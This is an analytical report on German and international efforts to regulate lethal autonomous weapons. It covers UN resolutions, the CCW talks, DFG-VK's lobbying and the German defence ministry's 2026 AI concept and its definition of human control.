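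| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Arranged informal talks in New York for 2025 |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Asked the CCW parties to finish the elements of an instrument |

Belarus, North Korea and Russia cast the three votes against in 2024, according to the United Nations. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* appears to refer to a further committee-stage vote in autumn 2026.

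These numbers overstate the support for a treaty, because it is easy to vote for more talks. Çetin and Menninger counted 125 states in favour of a binding instrument in November 2024, so at least 41 of the 166 that voted yes a few weeks later were not on that list. Of the ten official opponents they named, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Israel, only Russia voted against the resolution. The UN General Assembly has never opened treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. Its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) noted Guterres's call for a two-tier treaty but sent the work back to the CCW, "with a view to future negotiations".

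Germany called the CCW the most suitable forum in its submission of May 2024. The CCW parties had similarly described it in 2019 as the right place to balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns. The forum's main attraction is that the United States, Russia, China and Israel take part. Guterres and the president of the Red Cross committee, Mirjana Spoljaric, were also still relying on the Geneva talks in August 2026, when they appealed to states to begin formal negotiations at the November conference.

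A treaty made elsewhere would probably bind only the states willing to join it. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined the nuclear ban, and neither has Germany. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munition treaty. States that join can also withdraw, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have done from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

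But a CCW protocol would also bind only the states that ratify it. Because the CCW works by consensus, a military power such as Russia could spend ten years of talks weakening the text and then not join. Germany's choice is between a weak text that the military powers might respect and a stronger one that they would ignore at first. The talks of November 2026 make it doubtful that even the weak text will come soon.

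### The security objection

The military case against the campaign is mostly about Russia. If Germany gave up drones that can attack even when the enemy jams their radio link, and Russia kept them, German soldiers would be at a disadvantage in the war the Bundeswehr is preparing for. Supporters of autonomous weapons also expect them to make fewer mistakes. Explaining a vote against a UN resolution, Russia's representative said the weapons could be more effective than a human operator and "reduce the possibility of error", TechInformed reported.

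Çetin and Menninger anticipated this objection. They expected NATO states like Germany to avoid far-reaching arms control for fear of strategic disadvantages, and to try to use their technological lead while they had it. They reply that once the weapons are easier to make and trade, criminal networks and terrorists will get them too, and that software that finds targets faster will speed up wars for everyone. The General Assembly has listed similar dangers, including an arms race and miscalculation.

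This is a good argument for a treaty that everyone joins, but it doesn't address how Germany should defend itself against Russia if Russia stays out. The two-tier approach is a partial answer, since Germany could keep autonomous air defence and probably some autonomous weapons against vehicles, but it would have to give up autonomous systems that target enemy soldiers. Marxsen starts from the Bundeswehr's plans for weapons with autonomous capabilities but still concludes that Germany should press hard for international rules.

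### A pacifist society and a treaty that permits weapons

DFG-VK wants a Germany without armed forces, yet it is campaigning for a treaty under which armies could keep some autonomous weapons. In a March 2019 press release, it demanded a ban. By the end of 2023, Pletsch was describing the goal as a binding instrument under international law, a broader term that can include rules permitting some of these weapons. Çetin and Menninger, writing for two peace organisations, do not discuss the tension between such a treaty and DFG-VK's opposition to armed forces.

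The society could argue in its defence that the second tier would not legalise anything. Armies may already use autonomous weapons as long as they obey the existing law of war, and the treaty would only add restrictions. DFG-VK makes similar compromises elsewhere. For instance, it lobbies for a restrictive arms export law, even though such a law would still allow some exports.

The compromise has a political drawback, however, because once a treaty says which autonomous weapons are acceptable, governments can cite it against anyone who wants to ban those too. The Geneva talks were already heading that way in September 2026. States were discussing red lines for particular systems rather than a general ban, according to *UN einigen sich auf Definition von »Killerrobotern«* (Jaff, 2026).

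## Lobbying the Bundestag and the German policy change of 2026

DFG-VK spent between 40,001 and 50,000 euros on lobbying in 2025 and had 0.65 of a full-time post for it. These figures cover all its causes, including arms exports and conscription. In April 2026 the defence ministry introduced a rule under which the Bundeswehr may use some weapons without a person taking part in each attack. The rule is part of an internal regulation that the head of a ministry department approved and that did not need a vote in the Bundestag.

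### What the lobby register shows

The lobbying figures come from the Bundestag's register, in which organisations report their own spending in bands of 10,000 euros. In 2025, DFG-VK took in about half a million euros in membership fees and donations and spent between 40,001 and 50,000 euros on lobbying, equivalent to 8 to 10 percent of that income. Thomas Carl Schwoerer, one of its national spokespeople, donated an amount in the same band for a post at the national office with an emphasis on lobbying, so the work depends heavily on him. The post was empty for at least six weeks in the summer of 2025, shortly after the new government took office.

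DFG-VK spent more in 2022, between 60,001 and 70,000 euros, according to an older entry in the Bundestag's register. Schwoerer gave less that year, between 30,001 and 40,000 euros for lobbying and campaigns. The older entry also lists 31 to 40 people as working on lobbying. Since that comes to roughly 2,000 euros each, most were presumably volunteers or spent little time on it. The 2022 staffing figure is a headcount and the 2025 figure is in full-time equivalents, so they cannot be compared.

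DFG-VK named five lobbyists in 2023 and six in 2026. Only Marius Pletsch and Jürgen Grässlin appear on both lists. Elvin Çetin, who co-wrote the 2024 policy paper, is no longer listed.

Facing Finance, which lobbies mainly on autonomous weapons, reported no spending or staff time to the Bundestag for 2025. It may still have been active, since there may be nothing to report if Küchenmeister does the work unpaid. The association received no membership fees that year and at most 10,000 euros in donations.

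DFG-VK's registered legislative aims concern only arms exports and conscription, while WILPF Germany has listed a ban on autonomous weapons since 30 June 2024, according to the Lobbyregister's *Verbot von Autonomen Waffensystemen* (2026). Four days earlier, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, registered a similar aim. It wants Germany to start negotiating a treaty that would ban weapons outside meaningful human control and limit all others, as the Lobbyregister's *Einführung eines Abkommens über Autonomie in Waffensystemen* (2026) records. Stop Killer Robots wants a similar two-tier treaty, although the institute is not part of the campaign's German section.

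An entry like this shows only that an organisation has declared an aim, not whether anyone met a member of parliament, what they discussed, or whether it made any difference. A missing entry shows even less, because the category is meant for changes to laws and ordinances, and Germany's position at the UN is neither. That may be why Facing Finance registered no aim at all and why DFG-VK left out autonomous weapons. But WILPF Germany and the Future of Life Institute registered aims on autonomous weapons anyway, so DFG-VK could have done so too. Its choice suggests that exports and conscription matter more to it in its lobbying.

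The campaign's clearest documented contact with a member of the Bundestag is still a conversation with Katja Keul in Geneva in August 2019. The campaign sent its March 2019 letter to the foreign minister, not to parliament.

### What the parties asked and promised

The parties put forward the motions and questions in the Bundestag, and there is no sign that DFG-VK wrote any of them. Motions by the Greens and the Left for a worldwide ban failed. In 2020 the Left also submitted a *Kleine Anfrage*, a set of written questions that the government has to answer. *Autonome Waffen*, an investigation for the newsroom Correctiv (Eckert, 2026), quotes the government's reply that a human must continue to decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon, including its limits and conditions. The government added that the decision to use lethal force, and the responsibility for it, had to remain with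 people.

In their 2021 coalition agreement, the SPD, the Greens and the Free Democrats rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely beyond human control and promised to work actively to outlaw them internationally. Because of the word "completely", the pledge does not cover weapons over which a person has even a little control.

In early 2026 the far-right AfD, whose position was nearly the opposite of the campaign's, asked the federal government (Bundesregierung) 18 questions. The party worried that Germany was focusing on ethics while Russia and China moved ahead. In its reply, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the government distinguishes weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It wants an international ban on fully autonomous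 weapons and rules for systems with autonomous functions.

The government said less about responsibility. The AfD asked who would be liable if a software error led an autonomous system to attack civilians, which is also one of the campaign's main questions. The government replied that it could only assess this case by case. When asked about drone swarms too large for people to control meaningfully, it answered that the Bundeswehr always follows the law.

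The defence ministry sent these answers on 31 March 2026, nine days before its new AI concept took effect. It told the Bundestag that the concept was 46 pages long, plus annexes, and covered the lawful and responsible use of AI, but it did not mention the passage that later caused the argument.

### Human control without human interaction

The concept applies to AI throughout the defence ministry (BMVg) and the armed forces, from office software to weapons. It was secret for its first four months. The ministry announced it on 12 August and released a public version the next day, according to Fersen's (2026) article *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, published by the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, a group of Social Democrats concerned with peace policy. That same week, the Bundeswehr (2026) assured the public that people would still make the important decisions.

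BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) gives the same assurance that people keep control of critical decisions and that AI is a tool to support them. But the ministry adds that human control is not the same as human interaction. A person is to take part in selecting and attacking targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires this. The interaction needed depends on the situation, and less may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

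Fersen quotes a later passage that describes what control consists of instead. Germany and France consider human judgement sufficient if people understand how the system works, validate its rules of engagement, carry out the legal review that every new weapon needs, and set a precise framework for the mission. That framework includes the goal, types of target, duration and area.

In the earlier example of the loitering munition, a commander sends the drone to search a stretch of road for military trucks for two hours. After 40 minutes it finds something that fits the profile and dives. Nobody has looked at this truck or approved the strike, but a person chose the kind of target, the place and the time, so by these criteria the attack could count as under human control. Fersen objects that whoever sets a framework decides only about categories and no longer about the individual person the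 weapon attacks.

Eckert sees a clear shift from the government's 2020 answer, which tied decision, control and responsibility closely to a person. Eckert is mostly right, though the change was more gradual than it looks. The 2020 answer concerned the use of a weapon "as such", which could already mean a whole mission rather than each shot. In Geneva in 2019, Germany had accepted automated weapons and objected only to autonomous ones, narrowly defined. The new phrase "context-appropriate" control also predates the current government. The ministry took it from a declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons that Germany supported in Paris in February 2025, when Annalena Baerbock was still foreign minister.

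In 2026, the ministry stated in a rule for its own forces that a weapon may attack without a person taking part. The 2024 policy paper had called for a national directive with legal and ethical standards. The concept is at least partly such a directive, but it is much more permissive than the German section had in mind.

The ministry did address one of the section's concerns in a small way. Its extended AI training has to cover bias and discrimination, and a footnote there refers to UN Resolution 1325 on women, peace and security. Nothing indicates that the campaign led to this.

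### A ship under attack and a rescue under fire

When Correctiv asked for examples, the ministry gave two. In the first, a crew member activates a ship's defence system, which then fights off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by itself. This is the easier example to defend because a missile may leave only seconds to react, there are few civilians on the open sea, and navies have long had automatic defences against missiles. Using the system against boats is harder to defend, since boats have people on board and a fishing boat might look like an attacker.

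The second example is suppressive fire to rescue isolated soldiers, which is meant to keep enemy soldiers under cover and unable to shoot back while the others get away. The ministry said that this too could happen without further human interaction. The targets are positions on land with people in them. Some of those people may be wounded or trying to surrender, and the law of war protects them from attack.

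The ministry's description fits two kinds of system, which differ in who picks the positions. If a soldier marks a trench and a machine keeps firing at it, the machine has not selected a target, and the case resembles ordinary artillery. If the machine finds the positions itself, it selects and attacks places because people are in them. Stop Killer Robots would probably want to ban the second kind as a system that targets people.

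Correctiv also asked which steps of an attack, from finding a target to assessing the damage, a person must always decide. The ministry would not say. Its spokesperson said that the decision to use military force remains with people, but that the role of partly autonomous functions depends on the individual case. This answer leaves the limit undefined. More detailed rules may exist that are still classified, but the public and the campaign could not use them to judge what Germany allows.

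### The weapons Germany would still ban

The ministry agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons with the Foreign Office and put it in a footnote to the concept. To meet the definition, a weapon must be intended primarily to use lethal force against people alone. It must also perceive its surroundings and its own internal state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without any human influence or control.

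The definition resembles the one that Pletsch criticised in 2019. It replaces "self-awareness" with the perception of an internal state, a less exotic requirement that a drone monitoring its own battery arguably meets. But it still requires the ability to learn, and it covers only weapons meant for use only against people, which excludes a great many others. A drone built to destroy trucks falls outside the definition, even if it kills everyone inside them. It would also fall outside if it did not learn from its attacks, or if a person had any influence on it.

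The Bundestag's research service describes a much broader usage in its paper of 6 November 2026. It writes that most definitions come close to the Red Cross's, which clearly covers the truck-hunting drone.

The new meaning of control also affects what Germany wants banned internationally. The government told the AfD that it would ban only fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. If setting the mission's framework counts as control, a weapon that nobody supervises after launch can move from the banned category to the regulated one. Germany can then keep supporting a ban in Geneva without giving up anything the Bundeswehr is likely to buy.

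The government told the AfD that AI-assisted loitering munitions were essential to NATO's deterrence and Germany's security. In the concept, the ministry warns that German soldiers may face opponents who let machines decide whom to attack. But the government could say openly which weapons it wants to keep and propose limits on them. Such a proposal would be easier to debate than a definition under which almost nothing counts as autonomous.

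### Geneva in September and November

According to Eckert, Germany also argued at the UN talks in Geneva that a human does not need permanent direct control of a weapon, and it pressed for more leeway for autonomous weapons.

Germany's concept is closer to the campaign's position than it sounds, because a two-tier treaty would also allow some weapons that nobody steers continuously. According to the Bundestag research paper, the Red Cross wants limits on these weapons' types of target and on the area, duration and scale of their use. Most of these limits are also in the Franco-German mission framework. However, the Red Cross wants to make them legally binding and ban weapons that target people directly, whereas Germany's concept leaves the limits to whoever plans the mission.

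The expert group held its last session under its current mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and agreed on a non-binding report early the next morning. According to Fersen, Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that three years of work had been considerably diluted in the final hours. She said the definition of an autonomous weapon and the protections for civilians had both become weaker. The United States and Russia had pushed for softer wording into the night, and the United States particularly wanted flexibility on human judgement.

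Germany joined the consensus, but this is weak evidence that it liked the result. It could have objected, as Fersen points out, but an objection would have left the November conference with no agreed text.

The research service thought a binding protocol "rather unlikely" because of American and Russian opposition. The review conference two weeks later confirmed this. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. About a dozen states wanted to conclude a binding protocol within a year rather than by 2028, according to Løvold of Lex International. The pro-treaty majority then made one concession after another. The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and by two in the morning the text no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding. Russia still objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions", and these were also removed.

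Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will now continue until 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to the Associated Press.

A CCW protocol could have overridden parts of the AI concept, since the ministry writes that the Bundeswehr must implement what the CCW states decide. Without one, the general law of war and the ministry's rules govern what German soldiers may do with these weapons.

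### Reactions in Germany

In July, Frank Sauer and Vanessa Vohs of the Bundeswehr University in Munich welcomed the ministry's concept as up to date in an article headed "Bye bye, human in the loop". Christoph Marischka of the antimilitarist research group IMI replied that it contained no clear restrictions. According to Fersen, he also argued that the concept's way of describing human control was very rare in the literature and that, in German, it came almost entirely from one of the two academics who had welcomed the concept. If so, the ministry adopted a contested view rather than an expert consensus, though the view may still be right.

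The research service did not find autonomous weapons illegal in themselves. Soldiers must distinguish between civilians and fighters, keep the expected harm to civilians proportionate, and take precautions before an attack. They can make some of these judgements in advance, which supports the ministry's idea of a mission framework. But the researchers saw legal and ethical problems with judgements that depend on the situation at the moment of attack. A commander can decide beforehand that military trucks on a certain road are lawful targets, but cannot know whether a school bus will be next to one of them 40 minutes later.

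In December, Ralf Stegner, a Social Democratic member of the Bundestag, called for clearer rules on how the Bundeswehr uses autonomous weapons, referring to the AI concept, according to *Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen* (2026). None of these critics speaks for DFG-VK or its partners in the German section. Stegner is in some ways better placed than they are, because his party belongs to the governing coalition and holds the defence ministry, which could tighten the concept without waiting for the Geneva talks or a new law.
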